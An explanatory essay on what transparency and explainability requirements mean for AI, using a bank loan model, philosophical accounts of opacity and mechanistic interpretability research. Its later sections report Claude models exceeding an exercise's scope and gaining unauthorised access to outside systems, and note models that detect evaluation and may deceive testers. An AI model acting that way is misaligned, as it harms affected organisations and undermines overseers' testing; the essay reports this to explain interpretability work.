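# What transparency and explainability requirements mean for AI systems, and relative to whom they are set

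## What is being asked for when an AI system must be transparent?

An AI system is transparent when some audience has access to enough information about it for some purpose. A lack of transparency is called opacity. Laws, technical standards and ethics guidelines now require AI systems to be transparent. Often the same sentence also requires them to be explainable, which means that the people concerned can get explanations of the system that they understand. Many of these texts do not specify who these people are or what they need the information for.

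AI ethics guidelines often call for transparency, but they ask for different things under that name. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 guidelines from companies, governments, universities and non-profit bodies, 88 per cent of them published after 2016. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84, ahead of justice and fairness with 68. The survey counted any mention of explainability, interpretability, understandability, communication or disclosure as transparency. Some guidelines wanted developers to publish source code, while others wanted them to state a system's limitations, who was responsible for it, or how much money had gone into it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

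The European Commission's expert group on AI made transparency one of seven key requirements in its 2019 guidelines, but *Varieties of Transparency* (Andrada, Clowes and Smart) points out that the document never defines it further. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues) reports that expert witnesses before a UK House of Lords committee sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) collects seven definitions from different fields and concludes that the term is too overloaded to state a policy aim by itself. In October 2026, *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) still described transparency as "widely required but poorly defined".

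### A bank, a loan and six roles

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that one should ask to whom a system is interpretable, and they distinguish six roles that people can hold toward it. One of the cases they use to make this argument is a bank that uses a learned model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default.

| Role | In the loan example | What the person wants |
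|---|---|---|
| Creator | The bank's developers, or an outside software firm | To improve the system, for instance its accuracy or fairness |
| Operator | Staff who deal with customers, enter their data and receive the output | To enter the right data and pass on useful information |
| Executor | Senior staff who decide how outputs turn into offers and refusals | To make good lending decisions |
| Decision subject | The applicant | To challenge the decision, or to get a better one next time |
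| Data subject | Earlier applicants whose records trained the model | To control the use of their data |
| Examiner | The financial regulator or an ombudsman | To check compliance or investigate past decisions |

One person can hold several of these roles. A driver who plans a route with a phone app is its operator, executor and decision subject. In the bank, different people hold the roles, and their interests can clash. Tomsett and colleagues note that the lender may fear that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it.

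### How a network turns an application into a number

Suppose the bank's model is a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI. It works through a long series of simple calculations. The bank first converts the application into numbers. The program multiplies each number by a weight, which is a number fixed during training, and adds up the products. If the sum is negative, the program replaces it with zero. It repeats this with many different sets of weights, then does the same arithmetic on the results, and continues round after round until it produces a single number.

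A toy network with made-up weights illustrates the consequences. It has three inputs, each scaled between 0 and 1, and two intermediate sums, A and B.

| Input | Weight in A | Weight in B | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.5 | −2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Age | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Home address (as a district score) | 0.75 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For the first applicant, A is 1.5 × 0.6 − 2.0 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.6. B is −0.1, which becomes zero. The last step multiplies A by −1 and B by 2, then adds the results to get −0.6. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts that total into an estimated probability of default of 35 per cent. For the second applicant, A is negative and becomes zero, B is 0.5, the total is 1.0, and the estimated probability is 73 per cent.

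Raising the first applicant's age from 0.3 to 0.35 increases the estimated risk to 38 per cent, but raising the second applicant's age from 0.5 to 0.55 reduces it to 71 per cent. The weights are the same in both cases, but age acts through A for one applicant and through B for the other, and which of the two sums is above zero also depends on income and address. So the −2.0 in the table does not mean "age counts against you", and no one can say what it does mean without looking at the rest of the network.

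A program sets such weights during training. It repeatedly runs the network on the records of earlier applicants, compares each estimate with what the borrower actually did, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. As Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers choose the architecture, the learning procedure and the data, but typically not the final values of the weights. They can usually read all of those values, but may not know how they contribute to the system's behaviour, because the weights interact, as the two applicants illustrate.

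A patient reader can work through eight weights by hand, but large models have billions. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a dense web "that no human can easily decipher". *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* cites earlier research showing that one component can have different functions on different subsets of the inputs, much as the role of age shifts in the toy example. Zednik observes that many networks learn abstract representations that do not map neatly onto individual weights, and that knowing those representations is arguably far more useful for explaining what a system does than knowing the weights.

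### Four things the bank might have to provide

People who demand that the bank's system be transparent may want disclosure. The bank would then tell applicants that a model assesses them, which data it uses and how often it errs. Nobody has to understand the model's weights to disclose these things. Much of what the guidelines in the 2019 survey recommended was disclosure. Model cards, short documents in which developers state a model's intended uses and limits, are another form of it.

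Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. It is a property of the model itself, so a network with billions of weights has little of it no matter how much its owner publishes, while the toy network has a great deal.

An applicant who has just been refused will probably care more about an explanation of that one decision. Bank staff could give the second applicant one by changing her income and running the model again. At an income of 0.45 instead of 0.2, her estimated risk would have been 50 per cent instead of 73. This explanation is true, she can use it, and staff can find it without interpreting the network. But an explanation of one decision may not hold for other applicants. A higher age, for example, would have helped her but not the first applicant.

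Transparency can also mean openness about how an organisation works, as it does in politics. In an example from Andrada and colleagues, a journalist who wants more transparency from a parliamentary committee wants to see how and why it reaches its decisions. The bank's network only produces an estimate; 73 per cent becomes a refusal because someone in the bank set a limit. Openness here would mean disclosing who set that limit, whether staff may overrule it, and whether anyone outside the bank checks the results. Brännström and colleagues make the same point about a recruitment tool, where explaining why a candidate was rejected means explaining a whole process of criteria, competition and decisions, of which the algorithm is one part. The guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed include measures for this kind of transparency, such as audits, outside oversight and channels for whistleblowers.

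A bank can provide any one kind of transparency without the others. It could post all its model's weights online without telling applicants that a model had assessed them. It could also give each refused applicant an individual explanation while its developers had no general idea what the model had learned.

### Why the information is missing

What the bank would have to do also depends on why its system is opaque. Most writers on the subject start from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, which traced opacity to secrecy, a lack of technical expertise and the complexity of machine learning. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposes a remedy for each. It suggests countering secrecy with legislation that pushes decision-makers toward open-source systems, but concedes that corporate and governmental interests make this hard to achieve. It proposes addressing the lack of expertise through education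 and independent experts who advise the people affected. The remedy for complexity is to use a different model that people can interpret, even though it may be less accurate.

These remedies are not interchangeable. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), drawing on earlier work, distinguishes secrecy, which hides a model only from people without access, from complexity, which hides it from everyone. If the bank bought its model from a vendor that keeps the code secret, a court order could give the regulator's statisticians access to the code. The same order would not help an applicant who cannot read code, though an adviser might. If even the vendor's engineers do not know what the weights contribute, there is no hidden explanation for the regulator or the applicant to obtain. Removing one obstacle can also reveal another, and *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) warns that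 a model may turn out to be incomprehensible once it is no longer secret.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, with the most advanced AI models. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model protected as a trade secret. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess its reasoning if given access, so forced disclosure would solve most of the problem. With the most advanced models, Rost argues, full access to the weights and training logs is not enough. Some of these models can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently, so testers cannot simply rely on what they observe either.

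A more optimistic proposal is to fit systems with tools that generate explanations. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) recommends these tools both when people lack the expertise to understand a system and when the system is too complex even for experts, and it treats deliberate secrecy as the harder problem. The two uses differ more than this suggests. For a layperson, the tool translates something an expert could check, but when no expert understands the model, the tool has to discover the explanation first, and its users have much less to check it against.

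Complexity is not always the main obstacle, however, and *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that the literature overstates it. Companies and public bodies often keep systems secret on purpose, citing trade secrets or the risk that applicants will game the system, and the paper argues that these reasons can serve as cover for bias or poor design. Even when nobody can interpret a model, they can disclose the characteristics of its training data, its main design choices, its error rates and how these differ between groups. That seems right, and the bank could publish its error rates, but they would not explain why the refused applicant's estimate was 73 per cent.

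### Full understanding, or enough for someone's purpose

Suppose the bank drops its secrecy and hires staff who can explain statistics to customers. Whether its system is then transparent depends on how one reads the requirement.

Under the stricter reading, transparency means full understanding. Someone has to know how the network as a whole produces its behaviour, not just what it did with one application. This is the idea behind calling a network a "black box" and wanting to look inside it. Full understanding is appealing because a network may have learned something harmful that no applicant, clerk or regulator would think to ask about. As the arithmetic above shows, it is also difficult to achieve. According to Preece and colleagues, both the House of Lords committee and a leading paper on interpretability concluded that full technical transparency was realistic only for small models,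 such as shallow decision trees.

The alternative is to ask whether a particular person has what they need for a particular purpose. For Brännström and colleagues, a system is transparent to a stakeholder (anyone with a role toward it) to the degree that its structure contains answers to that person's legitimate questions. The same system can then be transparent to one person and opaque to another. The refused applicant knows what income would have changed her estimate, which may be enough for planning her next application. The regulator wants to know whether home address is standing in for ethnicity across thousands of decisions, and the applicant's answer doesn't show that. Under the stricter reading, the system is opaque to the applicant, the regulator and the bank until somebody can explain how the network works.

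The European expert group's guidelines allow either reading. They state that "data, system and AI business models should be transparent", without mentioning an audience. They then call for explanations "in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned".

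## Is opacity a property of the system or a relation to a person?

People who demand that "systems should be transparent" without saying to whom treat transparency as a property of the system, like its size. An engineer could then inspect the system once and certify it for everybody. If transparency is instead a relation between a system and a person, the engineer must know who the person is before certifying it. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif finds both views in the literature, often unstated, and thinks this is partly why philosophers disagree about whether opacity can be remedied.

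### Not knowing and not being able to know

Most of this literature starts from a definition that Humphreys (2009) gave for scientific computing in general. He gave it in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, a reply to two philosophers who thought that computer simulations raise few new philosophical problems. On his definition, a process is epistemically opaque (opaque with respect to knowledge) to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. One unknown element is therefore enough to make a process opaque, and the same process can be opaque to a trainee on Monday but not on Friday.

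Humphreys says little about which elements are relevant, except that it depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, for instance, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. For AI, Zednik counts an element as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain the output or some other element. A developer might cite a weight, and a bank clerk might cite the applicant's income.

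Humphreys then adds a stronger notion. A process is essentially opaque to X if it is impossible, given the nature of X, for X to know all the relevant elements. He means that no human or group of humans can "in practice reproduce or understand" the computation, and he dismisses appeals to a computer that works in no time at all as "a philosophical fantasy". The impossibility is practical rather than logical, since we can imagine without contradiction a person who lives long enough to check every step of a huge computation. Zednik also reads it as practical, a matter of limited time, money and computing power.

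Suppose the bank's network has a billion weights. Checking one multiplication per second, day and night, one person would need almost 32 years to get through a single loan application. A team of a hundred would need nearly four months, which is probably still longer than the applicant would wait. So the line between "impossible" and "far too time-consuming" can blur. The blog Crooked Timber (2026) doesn't specify which of the two it means when it discusses "Humphreys opacity", which it describes as the inability to survey the steps from a known input to a desirable output in time for whoever has to decide. In the bank, that would be the senior staff who approve loans.

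The word "essential" is therefore a little misleading, because what is impossible in practice now may become possible later. Humphreys accepts that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that people now have to simulate. Opacity also depends on the kind of agent. Greif points out that Humphreys allowed for computer-based science that is accessible to AI systems but not to humans.

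### Difficulty instead of ignorance

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys's first definition would count simple ignorance as opacity. A clerk who has never opened the bank's manual, for example, does not know how the bank processes applications, but she could look it up. For Beisbart, ignorance is a sign of opacity only if there is a barrier to finding out. He therefore defines opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A thing has its dispositions even when nobody is testing them, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

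Beisbart also sees a problem with the "relevant elements" in Humphreys's definition. If we divide a simulation into a few large steps, each is clearly relevant, but a scientist can often know the result of each. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Either way, the simulation may not be opaque on Humphreys's definition.

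Knowing every element might not be enough. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still not see which earlier values were responsible for a later one, or what would have happened if one step had gone differently. She would then lack understanding, which on the account Beisbart uses includes being able to work out how the outcome would change if its causes changed slightly, and which changes would have produced a slightly different outcome.

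His example is a British climate model that predicted the average sea level would rise 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. In one sense it is easy to know why the model produced this figure, because it had certain equations and starting conditions, and the computer solved the equations well enough. But it is extremely hard to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have made it 0.32 metres.

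Beisbart concludes that an application of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. He means scientists who have set the method up and just used it for the first time. On this account, opacity comes in degrees but does not vary from person to person.

One could object that scientists can rerun the simulation with different inputs. Beisbart answers that reruns take a lot of computing time, and that this difficulty is enough to meet his definition. He also answers that reruns give only limited insight. The first answer is weaker for the bank, where staff can get a new estimate almost instantly. The second applies better there, as the opposite effects of age on the two applicants in the toy network illustrate.

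### What a skilled developer may not know

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise and asks what can still be opaque to skilled people with full access. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used.

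Any of these can be missing while the others are present. Climate modellers often patch their programs with fixes that have no theoretical motivation, so the program may no longer follow the algorithm they started with. Cosmologists had long relied on two standard software packages before a comparison of their results exposed coding errors that nobody had noticed. When a cosmic ray corrupts the data in a balloon-borne telescope, nobody can discover this by examining the algorithm or the code.

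The bank could have a problem of this last kind. Suppose the second applicant's income was 0.45 but a clerk typed 0.2, so the network calculated her risk as 73 per cent instead of 50. A developer could study the algorithm and the code without finding anything wrong. The applicant would spot the mistake as soon as she saw the data the bank had entered for her, even though she cannot read code.

Creel also argues that following one calculation does not make a whole program transparent, since the easiest one to follow might end immediately in an error message. In a small neural network, developers can trace every step for a given input but still not know what rule the network has learned, so functional transparency is missing. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, thinks neural networks also lack structural transparency, because it is unclear how the weights carry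 out the learned rule. But he calls them fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since every weight can be inspected. Whether a network is transparent to its developer therefore depends on which fact about it the developer is supposed to know.

### About what, to whom and for what

In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) define transparency relative to an audience and a purpose. They argue that it is the state of affairs in which relevant and understandable information about some X is available and accessible to an audience A, so that the information is sufficient for A for a purpose P.

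They call transparency a "state of affairs" to distinguish it from openness, which is an attitude of people or organisations. A bank can be open without being transparent if it publishes thousands of pages that no one can follow. A leak can also make an organisation more transparent against its wishes, as Edward Snowden's disclosures did to the US National Security Agency. X can be almost anything, including the model, its training data, the reason for one decision, or the way a whole organisation works.

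Information is available if it exists. If the bank keeps no record of what the clerk typed, no request will produce one. Information is accessible if the audience can get it. It is inaccessible when a company refuses to hand it over, and may be when the company buries it in a footnote. It is understandable if the audience can grasp how its parts connect. Hayes and colleagues adopt Beisbart's minimum standard, that an expert could understand it, and add that in practice it must also suit the abilities of the people asking.

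Relevant information answers the question that the audience has. Giving more than that can make things worse, because technical detail may bury the answer. Whether the information is sufficient then depends on the purpose. In one of their examples, a loan applicant or her adviser wants the reason for a credit score in order to contest it. In another, a civil society organisation wants to know whether the whole scoring system is fair, and may need the training data, the results for different groups and the procedure by which the lender acts on the scores. (An applicant who has everything she needs to contest a refusal, but nobody to complain to, has a different problem from opacity.)

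Hayes and colleagues focus mainly on what they call moral transparency, where the purpose P is to give an account of how X supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals. The general definition also works for other purposes, such as repairing a fault.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) calls a model transparent, or interpretable, to a stakeholder if that stakeholder can understand it to a sufficient degree. A model is explainable to a stakeholder if it comes with a method whose output puts them in a position to understand why the model made its decision. On his account, grasping an explanation of something is enough to understand it, and grasping an explanation means accepting it and being able to use what it conveys about causes. An applicant who learns that her income lowered her score, and can work out roughly what a raise would do, understands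 the decision to some degree.

Fleisher explains what "understandable" means more fully than Hayes and colleagues do. But Fleisher's definition doesn't specify a purpose separately, and without one it is hard to say how much understanding is enough. It also covers only the model, so it leaves out who set the limit above which the bank refuses a loan. The three-place definition seems more useful for writing a requirement, and Fleisher's for checking whether the "understandable" part of it has been met.

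### How the verdicts differ

The definitions differ most clearly in two cases. In the first, the bank uses the toy network with eight weights and has published them, but the refused applicant cannot read code. In the second, the bank uses a network with a billion weights, and one of its developers can read all the code and records.

| Account | Small network, applicant | Large network, developer |
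|---|---|---|
| Humphreys | Opaque to her now, but not essentially, since she could learn the arithmetic | Essentially opaque, if every calculation is a relevant element |
| Beisbart | Hardly opaque, because scientists can easily understand it | Very opaque |
| Creel | Not covered, since the account concerns skilled users | The records of a run are clear, but the learned rule is unknown |
| Hayes and colleagues | Opaque until someone gives her information she can understand and use | Transparent for finding a typing error, opaque for finding out what the network learned |
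| Fleisher | Not transparent to her, but explainable if a suitable method comes with it | Not transparent, but perhaps explainable |

Beisbart defends his choice of audience by pointing out that whatever is difficult for scientists will also be difficult for laypeople. This is a good reason to call the large network opaque, but it doesn't justify calling the small one transparent to the applicant, who may be unable to follow something any scientist finds easy.

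If the large network assesses the applicant and she knows which income would have changed its estimate, Hayes and colleagues can call the decision transparent to her for the purpose of planning her next application. On Fleisher's account, the model is still not transparent to her, though it may be explainable. A requirement meant to help applicants could therefore be met even if the developers did not know what the network had learned.

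Humphreys's definition could give a similar result on Zednik's reading, in which different elements are relevant to different people. Beisbart raises the problem that if relevance depended on the agent's own interests, a process would stop being opaque to someone who did not care how it worked. The three-place definition can avoid this if whoever writes the requirement sets the purpose, since the applicant keeps her right to contest a refusal even if she loses interest in it.

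### Does the relational view reduce opacity to ignorance?

It would if being opaque to someone meant only that she does not currently know something. Humphreys's first definition has this consequence, and Beisbart's objection to it seems right.

But a relation to a person need not depend on what she currently knows. A staircase can be too steep for one person and easy for another, even if neither has tried to climb it. Similarly, an applicant who throws away a clear letter from the bank without reading it does not know why the bank refused her. Under Hayes and colleagues' definition, the decision can still be transparent to her, because she had the information and could have understood it. Fleisher's definition also depends on what a stakeholder is able to understand.

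Beisbart's account is also relational in this sense, since it measures difficulty for a particular group, average scientists. He disagrees with the other relational accounts about whether one audience should serve as the standard for everyone. A single standard makes sense for comparing scientific methods, but it is of little use to a refused applicant, who is not one of the scientists it is based on.

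### Does anything stay opaque to everyone?

*Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) makes a more serious objection. It argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't arise from any limitation of the people involved and doesn't change when their limitations do. If so, explaining that opacity by what somebody is unable to do would be a mistake.

For example, suppose the bank deletes its records every night, along with that day's version of the weights. A month later, nobody could establish why the second applicant received an estimate of 73 per cent, however clever or well trained they were.

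A defender of the relational view can accept this case, because a decision that is opaque to everyone is still opaque in relation to each person. In the terms of Hayes and colleagues, the information is no longer available, so the definition is not met for any audience. But Alvarado is right that the cause can lie entirely outside the people who want to know. The bank therefore has to start keeping records, because educating applicants or regulators cannot replace them.

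Other cases depend on what people can do with the tools they have. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* argues that when simulations are opaque, it is because developers neglected good software engineering, not because of human limitations. This explanation fits patched-up climate programs fairly well but trained networks less well, because no programmer wrote the weights, and tidier code around them would not reveal what rule they implement.

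Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, separate fundamental opacity from contingent opacity, which people may be able to overcome. They ask whether fundamental opacity occurs in high energy physics, and they identify one kind of contingent opacity that comes with simulations and another with machine learning. The rule learned by the bank's large network could well be contingently opaque. It may be opaque to the applicant, the developer and the regulator today, but someone with better methods might one day work out what the network's weights do, as long as the bank keeps the weights or some record of them.

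## What would understanding a whole network take, and who needs it?

Fully understanding a network would require knowing how it behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. The argument for demanding this is that the network may have faults nobody has thought to ask about, and if millions of people depend on it, those faults could do a lot of damage before anyone notices them.

### Faults that nobody thought to ask about

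One fault of this kind is the shortcut, which Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A network takes a shortcut when it predicts accurately by using features of the data that have little to do with the subject. For instance, it might sort medical images into "cancer" and "non-cancer" using non-medical information mistakenly left in them. If the test images contain the same information, the network will pass its tests and fail only when a hospital uses it on images without that information.

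Shortcuts are a problem for anyone who thinks transparency only means answering people's questions. A doctor may ask how accurate the network is, and a hospital may ask whether it works equally well for men and women. Both could get true, reassuring answers and still not learn that the network relies on the marks, because neither knows to ask about them. Ratti adds that shortcuts are hard to anticipate because networks often rely on things that don't match any concept people have.

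*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument about language models. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Developers therefore can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but they can only find tricks that get around the refusal by trying them.

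Amodei worries most about deception. Developers test for it by talking to their models, but a model that deceives people might also deceive the testers. He compares this to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable.

Several incidents in 2026 showed how easily developers can fail to foresee what a model will do. In one exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

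Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth only after noticing that the search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as these.

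These incidents are good evidence that tests and searches miss things, but weaker evidence that anyone needs to understand whole networks. Investigators found all four of the later incidents by reading records of what the models did, and studying the weights could not have revealed that somebody had left a test environment connected to the internet.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL are more concerned with dependence. In a 2026 editorial in *Science*, they argue that people are running out of time to keep AI intelligible, and that society may come to depend on systems it neither understands nor governs well (discussed in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* lists some of the trends behind their warning. For example, AI systems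 now design and refine other AI systems, and they can model human fear and uncertainty while people understand AI less and less.

The case for understanding a whole network is stronger when many institutions depend on the same one. An applicant refused because of a hidden fault in one bank's model can try another bank. But if every bank uses the same model, she gets the same refusal everywhere, and there is no independent system whose results might expose the fault.

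It is less clear how much understanding these arguments call for. Amodei considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how" AI systems work, but one can reject total ignorance without demanding full understanding. He also writes that progress is not "an all-or-nothing matter". His long-term goal is something like a brain scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. Such a scan would provide much more than a loan applicant would ask for, but less than a full understanding of the network.

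### Taking a network apart

Mechanistic interpretability tries to meet the strong demand by reverse-engineering networks. Researchers look for the concepts that a network represents, trace how these combine, and then change them to see whether the output changes as expected.

Researchers began with image-recognition networks, where some single neurons turned out to stand for recognisable things. A neuron is an intermediate sum, like those in the bank's toy network. Amodei describes one that detected cars based on whether another neuron had detected wheels underneath. In language models, most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and it allows a network to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

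A made-up example with two neurons shows how superposition works. The concept "river" activates only the first neuron, "music" activates only the second, and "mortgage" activates both. We therefore can't tell from the first neuron alone whether a text is about rivers or mortgages. If both neurons are active, the text could be about a mortgage, or about both music and a river. But texts about both music and rivers are rare, so "mortgage" is the better guess.

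Sparse autoencoders apply the same reasoning on a huge scale. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that researchers train on the neuron values of the network they want to study. If x is the list of those values, the autoencoder first computes a much longer list:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

It then tries to rebuild the original values from the longer list, as Df + c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this quantity as small as possible:

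|x − (Df + c)|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part grows when the autoencoder rebuilds the values badly. The second grows when many entries of f are active at once, and the number λ sets how much that matters. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder to describe each text with only a few entries. Each entry may then stand for one concept, which researchers call a feature. To find out what a feature means, they look at the texts that activate it most, or have another AI model do so. Anthropic, for example, found a feature that stood for genres of music that express discontent. But the rebuilt values never match the originals exactly, and whatever the autoencoder leaves out is also missing from the researchers' account.

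Features that act on each other form circuits. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to activate "Austin". This account could be wrong, because "Texas" might be active without contributing to the answer, so researchers test it by changing the features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". In a cruder intervention, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

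Amodei also describes an experiment in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but those teams knew the model had a flaw. A developer checking a new model doesn't know whether it has one, and has to decide when to stop looking.

### How much the best accounts cover

Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the researchers may have found at most about 3 per cent. He expected there to be millions of circuits, and by April 2025 Anthropic had traced only a small number by hand.

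Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it explained only part of the model's computation. The prompts were also short, whereas a model working as an agent may process many thousands of words before doing anything harmful.

None of these figures directly measures how much of a model's behaviour anyone understands. The 3 per cent could account for much more than 3 per cent of what the model usually does, because common concepts are easier to find than rare ones. That would help a developer who wants to know how the model normally answers questions about geography. It is less useful against unforeseen harm, which may well depend on a feature active once in a million conversations.

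Some researchers have concluded that complete accounts are the wrong goal for now. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems on which it could measure progress. One reason was that sparse autoencoders, which are designed to reveal what a network represents, had disappointed the team in practice. When its researchers tried to detect harmful requests from a model's neuron values, a simple classifier trained directly on those values explained very little but did better than classifiers that used the autoencoder's features.

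AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* notes that experts have been debating more intensely whether mechanistic interpretability is worth pursuing, though policymakers and the public tend to assume that it is. In 2025 Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems by 2027. But he also feared that AI would advance too quickly for this to help.

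### Where the opacity comes from

Whether researchers can ever complete such an account depends partly on what makes networks opaque. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts can't work out by inspecting it why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque if they can't work out by inspecting it how, in general, its weights resulted from its training data. A doctor can justify a diagnosis in corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

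Søgaard then examines five properties that writers have blamed for opacity. Networks are large, calculate with continuous values, and are nonlinear, meaning that a change in the input need not change the output proportionally. They also rely on internal variables with no defined meaning (he calls this instrumentality) and learn incrementally, from one small batch of data after another. To test a property, he adds it to a simple model that everyone considers transparent. If the model becomes opaque, that property is enough to cause opacity.

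One of Søgaard's simple models is a small decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules. It might sort objects by whether they are red and then by whether they are cylindrical. Such a tree is nonlinear, but anyone can follow it. The most common nonlinear step in networks, which replaces negative sums with zero, is also easy to understand. The bank's toy network uses this step, and Søgaard compares it to a simple tax system with a threshold. Continuous values don't cause opacity either, since a rule that treats people differently if they are above a certain height and age is easy to follow.

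Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity. Someone can explain why a model called a 50-word film review positive by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. As reviews get longer, the number of words that matter eventually exceeds what anyone can keep in mind, even if the model only weighs them against each other. A decision tree with a million nested rules would be just as hard to follow.

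But size doesn't cause training-opacity. Even in a huge model that only counts how often each word appears in positive reviews, one can easily explain any single number by repeating the count. Søgaard thinks each kind of opacity comes from just one of the five properties, and his examples suggest that incremental learning causes training-opacity. His simple models are transparent in this sense because the order of the data doesn't affect them. In a network, each batch changes the weights that the next batch acts on, so the same records in a different order can produce a different result.

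This test adds one property at a time, so it can't show the combined effect of two. In a very large linear model, income always counts the same, so the bank could still tell the second applicant exactly how a higher income would change her estimate. In a very large nonlinear network, the effect of income may depend on everything else in her application, as the effect of age did in the toy network. Nonlinearity therefore seems to make a large model more opaque, even though it may not be enough to make a small one opaque.

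Søgaard's argument about size is also a problem for mechanistic interpretability. If researchers found all billion features in a network, the list would be too long for anyone to grasp. Amodei raises a version of this problem when he asks what people would do with all the concepts and circuits if they knew them all. Someone would still have to search and summarise them, and any summary would leave things out. At best, then, fully understanding a large network would mean having a complete map and good tools for searching it, without anyone having the whole network in their head.

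Stein and Raidl (2026) examine training in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. A network's designers often can't explain how it learned. Secrecy can't be the cause, because they have full access to the network and can record every weight at every step. For example, researchers put great effort into explaining "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to handle new ones correctly, long after its performance on the old ones stopped improving.

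Stein and Raidl trace the problem to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. Training starts from random weights, and small differences between them can grow, much as a slight push decides which way a ball rolls from the ridge of a roof. Training also involves feedback, because each adjustment depends on weights that earlier adjustments produced. Finally, the outcome is sensitive to the training data. Developers can't remove these properties without fundamentally changing how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl think some of this opacity may be irreducible.

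Even if they are right, people might still come to understand a finished network. Amodei compares training to growing a plant, whose exact shape nobody can predict, but a botanist can cut open a grown plant and study how it works. The history of the weights matters more to a developer who wants to prevent a fault from returning in the next version. It also matters to someone who wants to know what difference her old loan records made in training the bank's model. Søgaard warns that current methods for answering her question are unreliable, because networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can be influenced by different records.

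### Who would be better off with it?

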